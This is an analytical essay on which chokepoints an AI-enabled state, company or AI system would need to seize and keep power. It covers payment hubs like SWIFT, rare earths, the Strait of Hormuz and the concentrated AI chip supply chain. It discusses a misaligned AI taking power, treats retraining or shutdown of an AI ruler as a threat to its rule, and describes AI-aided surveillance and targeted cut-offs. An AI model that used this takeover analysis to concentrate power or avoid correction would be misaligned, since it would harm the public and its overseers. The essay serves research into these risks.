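# Which chokepoints an AI-enabled actor would need to seize and keep control

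## What a chokepoint is and what lasting control requires

A chokepoint is something that many people depend on, that one or a few actors control, and that nobody can quickly replace. Straits and canals are the oldest examples, and newer ones include payment systems, mineral refineries and chip factories. As AI takes over work that used to need many people, researchers have begun to ask whether someone could combine AI with control of a few chokepoints to take and keep control of a country or the world. They disagree about which chokepoints would matter most, and some doubt that any of them would be enough.

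Three kinds of actor come up in these discussions. The first is a state, or more often its leader, who uses AI against the institutions meant to keep leaders in check. The second is a company that builds AI, or the person who runs it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, groups heads of state with company leaders because both have so far needed a coalition (generals and senior officials, or boards and executives) that could remove them. The third is an AI system acting on its own. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned both of AI itself seizing power and of autocratic states using it for repression, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

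Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output is good enough, rather than writing it line by line. Training a model and running it afterwards both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is one of the main drivers of progress in AI, along with better algorithms and more data, and the amount in use has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system may still be very good at its job, and the worry about a takeover is mostly about misaligned systems that are this capable.

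### Three tests for a chokepoint

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, sets three conditions for a chokepoint. A single country, or a coalition of close allies, must hold a dominant share of the market, by which Fishman means a near-monopoly, typically around 90 per cent. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. The holder must also be able to hurt the target badly while suffering little harm itself. People often use the word more loosely, for almost any dependence that worries them.

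Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products, pass all three tests. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's supply. A new mine typically takes nine years to reach production, and even the US Treasury secretary's hopeful estimate for breaking China's hold was two years. As for harm, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of neodymium, just one of these metals, would cut US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the loss would still be far larger than China's export earnings.

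Medical masks turned out to be a false chokepoint, though China's hold on the supply looked alarming in January 2020. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American factories met less than a tenth of domestic demand. When China curbed exports at the start of the pandemic, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, so China's large market share did not give it lasting control. Masks were plentiful by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

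Fishman also gives examples that fail the other two tests. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 per cent of global imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to most of the world. Brazil and China both set records for total exports in 2025 despite American tariffs. Canada is far more exposed because it sends over 75 per cent of its exports to the United States, but tariffs on those goods also hurt Americans. One economist put the cost of a 25 per cent tariff at about $700 per American household. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was 3.1 per cent.

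A holder's ability to close a chokepoint without hurting itself may depend on tactics as much as on trade figures. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war of 2026, analysts assumed that Iran would not close the strait, because doing so seemed to require scores of sea mines, which would also have endangered Iran's own exports. Instead, Iran struck a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stayed away, while those carrying Iranian oil kept sailing. Fishman writes that the strait has no alternative routes, which is slightly too strong. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) mentions Saudi and Emirati pipelines that can carry part of the volume around the strait, which reduces the leverage from closing it but does not eliminate it.

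Wood also uses a broader definition, under which a chokepoint is any concentrated point of passage or dependency whose disruption spreads well beyond the site. This includes disruptions nobody controls, such as a drought that lowers the Panama Canal's reservoirs. Fishman's definition is more useful for a question about seizing power, because all of it concerns who controls the point and how much closing it would hurt them. His tests are about countries, but they apply to a firm or an AI system with little change.

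Wood argues that, even under his broader definition, a shortage of skilled workers can hold back a whole economy without being a chokepoint, unless the shortage is in one specific node whose failure blocks the rest. The same limit applies to the obedience of soldiers and officials. There are a great many of them, spread over a whole country, so their obedience is a chokepoint only to the extent that they can act together or a few of them can stop the others.

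### The power to deny and the power to command

Some chokepoints are hubs, meaning network nodes that carry a large share of all traffic. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two powers held by whoever governs a hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub, and the panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through it.

Ruling takes both the power to deny, which stops others from acting, and the power to command, which gets things done through people or machines that carry out instructions. A closed hub gives its holder only the power to deny. The holder can cut people off, and can watch them to help decide whom to cut off, but doing so does not collect taxes, staff courts or keep the electricity on.

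Specialists dispute how much control Iran gained over the Strait of Hormuz. Kasapoglu says that the Revolutionary Guard navy's mines and swarms of small craft are meant to deny others the use of the sea, not to control it. Bradford (2026), in *Iran's Sea Control Does Much More than "Close" the Strait of Hormuz*, argues that Iran had won real sea control over a vast area and was using it to direct shipping. Even if Bradford is right, Iran did not control the countries that the shipping came from. It could hold up a Saudi cargo but had no means of running a Saudi ministry. Iran's hold on the strait also weakened. Sharifi, in *Iran's Hormuz Leverage Is Fading, But It Isn't Gone*, reports that Gulf oil flows have since returned to prewar levels, with tankers relying on American military protection and costly workarounds.

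Coercion turns the power to deny access into the power to command. The holder threatens to cut the target off unless it obeys. This can work on even the strongest opponents; Fishman credits the closure of Hormuz with forcing Washington to shift its war aims. But when a government gives in to sanctions, its own officials carry out the new policy, and they have good reason to drop it once the threat weakens. A would-be ruler who relied on coercion alone would need other people's institutions to keep working, and the people running them to stay afraid, possibly for decades.

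*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) draws a related distinction between a state's despotic power and its infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but had trouble reaching subjects who were out of sight. Leaders of modern democracies cannot kill opponents or seize their property at will, but their governments can tax income at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within a day.

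A usurper would most need infrastructural power, which a hub does not supply and which seizure by force may damage. Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotism, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is a passing comparison in a theoretical essay, and other differences between the three countries could explain the gap. Still, it suggests that people who obey out of fear may do their jobs worse, a problem that plans for a takeover tend to leave out.

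### What control has to survive

Taking power and keeping it are separate problems. Stead and Hobbs count a concentration of power as extreme only if a small group gains power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so firmly that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A coup that looks complete at first but collapses after a week does not meet the entrenchment condition.

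Control is durable if it survives the things that normally end it: revolt, defection by insiders, foreign pressure, and the death or replacement of the ruler. A regime can survive the fall of its ruler. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) describes three possible outcomes when an autocrat loses power: elected leaders take over, a rival group founds a new autocracy, or someone from the same ruling circle succeeds the autocrat, in which case the regime survives.

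Coups by elites long threatened dictators more than popular protest did, according to the editor's note to Kendall-Taylor's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, although the Arab Spring of 2011 drew attention back to protest. The effect of foreign pressure is harder to isolate because it often works by encouraging coups or protests.

The record suggests that succession is less of a weak spot for one-man rule than people expect. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that these deaths rarely led to regime change. The regime was still intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent after every other kind of exit, such as coups, civil wars and foreign intervention (both figures are from ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*). A researcher in Meduza's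 *A very grim portrait* (2023) estimates that even intensely personal regimes outlive their leaders about 80 per cent of the time.

Those percentages somewhat overstate how durable dictatorships are. One year is a short test, and rulers who die in office are the ones nobody managed to remove, so their regimes were probably sturdier than most. The same researcher told Meduza that the early years of personal rule are the uncertain ones, before the leader has purged rivals and made the regime safe against coups. For a new usurper, those years therefore matter more than what happens after the ruler's death.

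The threats on this list would take a different form if the ruler were an AI system. Succession would mean that developers retrain it, switch it off or replace it with a newer model, and the insiders who might defect would include whoever keeps its data centres running. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken every old threat to a ruler, which would make AI-backed control unlike any earlier dictatorship.

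### Four sources of power

To see what a given chokepoint leaves out, it helps to have a list of what power is made of. Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, a history in several volumes, gives four sources:

- Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning and shared norms. It spreads wherever people talk to one another, so no single hub contains it.
- Economic power comes from organising production and exchange. It penetrates daily life more than the others do, but the changes it brings are usually slow.
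- Military power comes from organised violence, and it can change things very quickly. Treating it as a source separate from the state is the most distinctive part of the scheme, according to Hall and Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*.
- Political power comes from making binding rules for a territory from a centre, which is the thing that states do and other organisations mostly do not.

Mann holds that no single source of social power can shape a society as a whole, because each has to mix with the others. Most candidate chokepoints fall short by this standard. Someone who controls a payment network has a great deal of economic power but no army. A general who has surrounded the capital still needs people to run the tax office and a reason for the public to accept the new regime.

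Mann leaves technology off the list because, he writes, science builds great techniques of power but usually in the service of others. The physicists who made nuclear weapons possible, for example, did not go on to govern. An AI company is better placed than a physicist because it owns and sells what it builds, but it would still have to turn the technology into one of the four sources or find a government to do so on its behalf. Mann's generalisation comes from societies in which all four sources depended on human cooperation, and it may not hold if machines can replace much of that cooperation. Even so, the burden of proof falls on anyone who says that one chokepoint would be enough.

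### The rival answers

Many analysts of economic coercion focus on the hubs of world trade, payments and data, which a government can close to its enemies. Others focus on AI's own inputs, especially advanced chips and the few companies that can make them. Scholars of coups and dictatorships argue that rulers fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, so a usurper must keep their cooperation or replace it. Another view is that exclusive access to the strongest models is decisive, because a small group that had it might use the models to gain everything else. Some writers think nobody has to seize anything, because the public can gradually lose control as institutions hand more of their work to AI. Sceptics argue that all leverage weakens as its targets find substitutes, though others reply that AI might let a ruler entrench their power before that happens.

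## The view that payment, data and trade hubs give control

Companies built most of the world's hubs to save money, not to give governments power. Farrell and Newman explain how governments gained that power anyway, starting from the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks, a few nodes have many ties and the rest have only a handful.

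Networks tend to grow more lopsided over time. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, and repeated often enough, this bias produces a few very large hubs. Many services also become more useful as more people join, so users gather on whichever one is already popular. The operator of a busy hub also learns more from its traffic, which gives others another reason to connect to it. Even users who dislike a hub find it hard to leave. A bank that abandons the main messaging system, for example, gains nothing unless the banks it deals with move at the same time.

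Earlier scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected the gaps in global networks to fill in and the inequalities to shrink. The opposite happened with SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York bank was building. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year, making it a much bigger hub than the one the banks had wanted to avoid.

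### Jurisdiction and institutions

A hub is useful to a government only if the government can give orders to whoever runs it. Farrell and Newman argue that this requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies suited to using it. A state with both can watch the hub's traffic and cut others off. A state with jurisdiction but only some of the right institutions may be able to do only one of these, and where several states share jurisdiction, they have to agree. Few states qualify, because most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States.

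Jurisdiction over a hub is not enough to control it, as the European Union's experience with SWIFT shows. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and its members had to agree unanimously before they could use SWIFT against anyone. The United States had the agency and the legal powers, and SWIFT kept a copy of its records within reach of US law, at a data centre in Virginia. SWIFT had refused a request for data from an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992, but it could not easily resist the subpoenas that the Treasury issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist financing.

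On the internet, by contrast, the United States collected information but did not cut other countries off. Roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. American intelligence agencies used this position to collect information on an enormous scale, by compelling technology companies to produce records and by copying traffic as it crossed the networks of firms such as AT&T. But the United States had no laws that would have obliged technology companies to exclude other countries, and it wrote exemptions into its sanctions so that Iranians could keep using communication tools.

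This pattern is what the theory predicts, but the internet case supports the theory less strongly than the SWIFT case does. Farrell and Newman also report that several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. The United States may therefore have left others connected because it did not want to cut them off, rather than because it could not, and the case does not distinguish between these explanations. Farrell and Newman present their study as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and two cases cannot establish much more than that.

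### What cut-offs have won

The best evidence for the power of a payment hub is the removal of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions had been using the system. In February a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and in March the EU barred SWIFT from serving the banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected those banks, including Iran's central bank. Western governments wanted limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2015 Iran accepted such limits in return for sanctions relief that included reconnection to SWIFT. The ban was only part of the pressure, since Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil, and nobody can say how much the ban achieved alone. The Islamic Republic stayed in power throughout, and it negotiated and carried out the deal itself.

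In 2018 the United States left the deal and threatened to bring back the SWIFT restrictions, this time against European objections. SWIFT again disconnected key Iranian institutions, which suggests that Washington's power over the hub had grown beyond what shared jurisdiction, strictly read, would imply. But Iran did not accept new terms, and from 2019 it enriched uranium beyond the limits it had agreed to in 2015. The same hub was used against the same target in both episodes, with opposite outcomes. This supports the objection in *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that Farrell and Newman explain who has leverage but attribute the target's response to its place in the network, leaving out its domestic politics.

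After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT, froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves and later restricted purchases of Russian oil. They wanted to make Russia end the invasion or, failing that, to leave it less money to fight with. Russia did not withdraw, and its economy shrank only slightly in 2022 before growing again in 2023. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) attribute the muted effect partly to the fact that Russia had been developing a domestic payment system and connecting to Chinese ones since it seized Crimea in 2014. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), by the same three economists, notes that China and India also kept buying Russian oil. In addition, the first round of SWIFT bans spared the banks that handled most payments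 for Russian gas, because Europe still needed the gas.

China won more, and faster, with its 2025 controls on rare earths. In April, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago. Under a truce reached in June, China sped up licensing and the United States lifted restrictions on exports such as ethane and chip-design software.

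In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered even foreign-made products containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later, he and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year pause. The United States halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to the fentanyl trade and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. China suspended the October controls and promised to buy American soybeans, but kept the April licensing system. China had obtained changes in US policy, but had to make concessions in return.

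*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, observes that power over refined minerals is exercised through export licences rather than prices. A high price affects every buyer, whereas an official can grant one company's licence and delay another's. Companies also complained that China's licence forms required sensitive details about their customers and products. If so, the licensing system let Beijing gather information about companies (the panopticon effect) as well as restrict their supplies (the chokepoint effect).

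Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 fits the theory less well. Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the oil market was too diversified to have a single point of control. Its buyers and sellers are diverse, but a large share of the oil still has to leave the Gulf by one route. Iran also held the strait by force, so it needed no legal authority over the ships. If Fishman is right that the closure changed American war aims, Iran won a concession that few sanctions campaigns have matched, though its leverage faded once tankers sailed again.

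### When a company holds the switch

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, in the first months of the 2022 invasion. Musk says he refused a Ukrainian request in September 2022 to activate coverage around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in September 2022, and that an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

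Even by Musk's own account, one businessman prevented a military operation by a state at war. But he could not make Ukraine's army do anything else, and he did not have sole say over the service for long, because in 2023 the US Defense Department signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine.

In other cases, a company has run the chokepoint while a government decided when to use it. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and that his British bank accounts were frozen. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. The pressure made Khan's work harder, but in July the judges refused a request to withdraw the warrants. The court later decided to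 replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

Microsoft also suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner in July 2025. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. A company with customers in many countries must obey many governments, and each can punish it for obeying the others. The Starlink case is therefore a more worrying precedent, because the owner made that decision himself.

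Governments often have good reasons to press companies rather than other governments. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), also by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, uses the example of an American campaign to make a small European country give up telecoms equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. If the equipment becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, each firm that gives it up makes it less attractive to the rest, who become easier to pressure. When the United States threatens firms separately, each considers only its own losses, whereas the country's government would also consider the effect on other firms and resist harder.

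Pressing the government has a different advantage. The firms that an American cut-off would hurt most may not be the ones using Huawei, and a government has authority over the whole economy, so it can make firms stop using Huawei to protect the others. The model assumes that the government stays passive while its firms are pressured, which the paper acknowledges is a significant simplification. The model still suggests how a chokepoint holder with modest leverage could gain more by dealing with many people one at a time.

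### Why a near-monopoly is worth far more than a large share

Leverage rises sharply as market share approaches 100 per cent. Clayton and colleagues argue that a holder with 95 per cent of a market has far more power than one with 85 per cent, because a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if an alternative supplier has even a tenth of the market. Most of the damage to American financial power would therefore come from a Chinese alternative growing from 1 per cent of the market to 10 per cent, and further growth would do progressively less damage.

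The arithmetic comes from a standard economic model in which a buyer combines goods from many suppliers. A number written σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one supplier's goods can replace another's. Suppose a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share s of its spending. In the model, each supplier contributes to a price index in proportion to its share, so losing them leaves a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. Converting that sum back into a price shows that the buyer's cost rises by the factor

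(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

The table gives the result for two values of σ. At 2, replacement is fairly difficult, and at 5 it is fairly easy.

| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplies by (σ = 2) | Cost multiplies by (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |

Losing a supplier with a 13 per cent share raises the buyer's costs by 15 per cent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, and by about 4 per cent if it is 5. Losing one with a 90 per cent share raises them tenfold at σ = 2 and by 78 per cent at σ = 5. Losing a customer lowers export prices rather than making supplies more expensive, but Clayton and colleagues show that the logic is similar. The United States accounts for roughly 13 per cent of world imports, and a threat not to buy is weak when other buyers are easy to find.

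Common measures of concentration can understate how steep the curve is. The economist Albert Hirschman devised an index of trade concentration in 1945 to study the power of nations, and competition authorities now use a version of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), to study firms. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. If one supplier grows from 85 to 95 per cent of the market and a single rival has the rest, the HHI rises by only about a fifth, but at σ = 2 the cost of losing the dominant supplier triples.

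The formula has two limits when applied to chokepoints. It works only when σ is above 1. Below that, the goods are complements and losing any one of them stops production. It also measures the rise in the cost of one group of goods, and a group that makes up a small part of total spending may look unimportant. If payment services took 1 per cent of a firm's spending, and the model treated them as an ordinary expense, a tenfold rise in their cost would raise the firm's total costs by only about 2 per cent. A firm that could not pay its suppliers or staff would be in much worse trouble than that. Similarly, a car factory spends very little on rare-earth magnets but cannot finish a car without them.

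The loss that a threat would cause also limits what the holder can demand. In the models of Clayton and colleagues, a target obeys only if obeying would harm it less than the punishment would. Changing a vote at the United Nations may well meet that condition. Leaders who surrendered the government would lose almost everything they have, perhaps including their freedom, so even a very painful cut-off might not persuade them.

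An actor that holds a chokepoint can demand more by combining threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across different relationships. China's Belt and Road programme packages loans with construction projects and manufactured goods, and a borrower that defaults on the loans risks losing all three. By the same reasoning, an actor that held payments, cloud services and a critical mineral could demand more than an actor that held only one of them.

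### Who coerces whom, and how often it works

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, measured how unequal the capacity for harm is across the world economy. They used trade data for 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate what would happen if each of the 3,160 pairs of countries stopped trading. Buyers and sellers in the model look for replacements among their existing partners, but 30 per cent of the displaced trade never recovers. The country that loses a smaller share of its economic activity counts as the more powerful.

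In the median pair, the share of activity the weaker country loses is more than four times the share the stronger one loses. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 of its partners, and China is against all but one. A complete break between the United States and China would reduce China's activity by 1.4 per cent and that of the United States by 0.6 per cent. The trade balance hardly predicts which side is stronger, since the country with the surplus is stronger in only 54 per cent of pairs.

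This measure fits the record of who starts economic conflicts. Bhattathiripad and Veetil compiled 36 decisions between 1998 and 2022 to begin restricting trade in goods with another country, and the initiator was the stronger side in 32 of them. In a larger database of sanctions, the sender was the stronger side in 170 of 185 episodes. American and Chinese cases favor the measure because those two countries are stronger than almost any country they could target, but excluding episodes in which either was a sender still leaves 94 of 109. Countries that retaliated were usually the weaker side, as expected if a stronger country had acted first.

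These results don't show that the stronger side gets what it wants. In the rare-earth dispute of 2025, China won concessions from a country that the model ranks as stronger. The model compares what each country would lose if all their trade stopped, and its 50 industries are too broad to isolate a single group of metals. A country can have less overall trade power than another and still control a chokepoint.

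In the model, the largest loss any country would suffer from a break with a single partner is 14.2 per cent of economic activity, for Belarus if it stopped trading with Russia. Vietnam would lose 11.5 per cent in a break with China, and Mexico 10.9 per cent in a break with the United States. Those would be severe recessions, but governments have survived worse. The estimates assume that the target's other trading partners do not stop trading with it too.

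The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues. They scored 204 sanctions episodes, most from the twentieth century, on how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They judged 34 per cent at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the sender wanted a modest change of policy and about 31 per cent when it wanted to change the regime or bring about democracy.

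Robert Pape disputed an earlier edition of that study in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He accepted only five of the 40 successes it listed. He argued that force had settled 18 of them and that in eight there was no evidence the target had given in. His standard was strict, since he counted only cases in which the target conceded the sender's main demand and no better explanation existed. But if armies decided many of the apparent successes, the record is weaker evidence of what an actor without an army could achieve by controlling a hub.

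Both counts may understate the power of threats. When a threat is frightening enough, the target gives in before anyone imposes a sanction, and the episode never appears in a list of sanctions. Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats are the hardest to observe. The sanctions that senders impose will tend to fall on governments that had already decided to hold out.

### From concessions to rule

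The strongest example of financial pressure on a major power is probably the Suez crisis of 1956. British troops had landed in Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, and traders were selling the pound heavily. The United States threatened to sell pounds too and to block the emergency loans that Britain needed to defend the currency. Britain withdrew its troops, but the United States gained no power to run the country. The prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned within weeks, another Conservative replaced him, and British officials continued to govern.

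Nazi Germany went further in the 1930s, when it deliberately made the farming countries of southeastern Europe depend on it both as a market for their crops and as a supplier of industrial goods. Germany spread its own trade across several of them, so losing any one would do it little harm. This case led Hirschman to write about trade and power. Dependence gave Berlin a great deal of influence but did not secure obedience. Trade had brought Yugoslavia close to submission, and its government joined Germany's alliance in March 1941. Army officers overthrew that government two days later, and Germany resorted to invasion in April.

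A government can also use a payment hub against its own people. In February 2022 Canada invoked emergency powers that led banks to freeze about 280 accounts linked to the protest convoys blocking the centre of Ottawa. The freeze put pressure on the protesters, but police still had to clear the streets. The hub added to the power the government already had through its courts, police and electoral mandate.

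No case in this record shows that controlling a hub is enough to rule a population. Control of hubs has helped to extract a nuclear agreement, tariff cuts, a military withdrawal and changes in war aims, and it has made wars and court cases more expensive to pursue. In each case, the target's institutions or the hub holder's existing ones carried out whatever followed. Nobody has yet tried to govern by holding several near-monopolies at once, so that might work better.

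### Where AI would strengthen a hub-holder

AI would most obviously help a state that controls a hub to read the traffic passing through it. The state can copy far more than its analysts have time to study, and much of the useful information is in ordinary language rather than structured records. Clayton and colleagues used large language models to read analysts' reports and transcripts of companies' earnings calls. The models identified which firms were under pressure, which policies were causing it, and how each firm was responding, and could do this almost in real time. For example, Chinese firms reacted to American chip controls by spending more on domestic research.

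Academics can use such a method to study coercion, and a hub-holder could use it to learn which threats were working and which targets were quietly building alternatives. It would probably find private traffic harder to interpret than company transcripts, because people who know someone is watching encrypt their messages, use code words or move elsewhere. But even a rough, up-to-date picture of who depends on whom would give the holder an advantage over governments that work from annual trade statistics.

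The second gain would be in choosing whom to cut off. Broad sanctions hurt bystanders and the sender's own companies, which is one reason Europe spared the Russian banks it needed for gas payments in 2022. A system that could judge each payment or account separately might let a holder punish opponents while sparing its friends and itself. More dependencies would then pass Fishman's test that the holder suffer little harm. The sanctions on Khan show that a single person can already be cut off without AI. Doing the same to a million people, with a separate decision about each, would once have taken a large bureaucracy whose members could leak, stall or refuse. AI could remove much of that obstacle, although mistakes on that scale might turn people who had never opposed the holder against it.

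AI might also help a hub-holder design the pressure it applies. In work sponsored by the US Army Research Office, Gurney and colleagues modelled a state that tries to influence another country indirectly, through the interests of its citizens and companies. In their model, the pressure works smoothly until the target's government recognises its source and begins to resist. They compared 972 abstract designs in simulation and used language models to turn some of them into concrete policy proposals. This was a proof of concept, and the shift from compliance to resistance is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about real governments. If the assumption is roughly right, AI would be most useful to a hub-holder before its targets noticed the pressure, and openly demanding obedience would forfeit that advantage.

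## The view that AI's own inputs are the decisive chokepoint

One view is that if advanced AI becomes the main source of power, whoever can withhold the inputs needed to make it decides who has that power. Payment systems and shipping lanes, by contrast, would give leverage to whoever held them even if AI did not exist.

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is much easier to control than data or algorithms, because of four properties. Compute is detectable, since training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that suppliers can withhold it, because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy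 can duplicate and share. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure how fast they work. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of chip production, so a government that can give orders to those firms can affect everyone who needs chips.

Sastry and colleagues wrote for policymakers who want to make AI safer, but the same four properties would also help a usurper, and the paper lists concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. The argument also assumes that AI will matter more than armies, money or law. Even if it does, whether controlling the inputs gives an actor control of the AI depends on how the supply chain works.

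### How concentrated each step is

A company that offers a model to the public usually runs it in a cloud provider's data centre. The data centre's AI chips each combine a processor with fast memory in a single package. Factories print the processors with lithography machines, and everything in the chain needs refined minerals and electricity. Piyush Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* compares most of these steps using the HHI, a measure of market concentration on which a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

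| Step | Largest share | HHI | Home of the main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | China, United States |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | United States |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | mostly United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| AI chips | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,396 | United States |
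| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | China |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | China |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | China |

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is a good example of how the index works. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it, and the largest of them has 57 per cent of the market. If the other two have 22 and 21 per cent, the index is

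57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is Akimitsu's figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. That is about 2.4 for memory, nearly nine for model use and only 1.2 for packaging.

Akimitsu leaves small suppliers out of the sum where a source groups them together, so the figures are minimums. This makes little difference when one supplier is very large. TSMC's 90 per cent share of packaging alone contributes 8,100 to the index, and a single rival with the remaining 10 per cent would add only 100. The paper gives no index for AI chips, but an 86 per cent share alone contributes 7,396.

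The figure for models is the least reliable in the table because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot through its maker's own app. Those users probably mostly choose a few famous products, so the real market may be a good deal more concentrated. The result also changes when concentration is measured by country instead of by firm. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's data and American ones 41 per cent, which gives an index of about 4,000. Akimitsu reports a higher index of 5,539 for 2026, but it is based on only 23 models.

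The mineral figures are for countries too. China has many refiners, and treating them as a single supplier makes sense only because the Chinese government can tell all of them whom to supply. Taiwan's 92 per cent share of the most advanced processor manufacturing is also a national figure. It comes from a 2021 report, published before TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, so it is probably somewhat out of date.

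Electricity does not fit on the scale, because no single firm or country controls it, but new supply is slow to arrive. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 per cent. Officials who approve connections can therefore delay a new data centre, but their authority is local and a developer can look for another site.

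Other evidence supports the order of the steps better than the exact shares. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration in the business ties between companies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its index is 0.054 for compute and hardware, 0.036 for models and 0.026 for data (540, 360 and 260 when multiplied by 10,000). These values are far below Akimitsu's, partly because the study includes so many companies (1,204 for models alone), most of which supply nothing critical. But compute is again more concentrated than models. Fishman also puts China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90 per cent. The figures for memory, packaging and AI chips are market analysts' estimates and can change from one quarter to the next.

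### Paying more and going without

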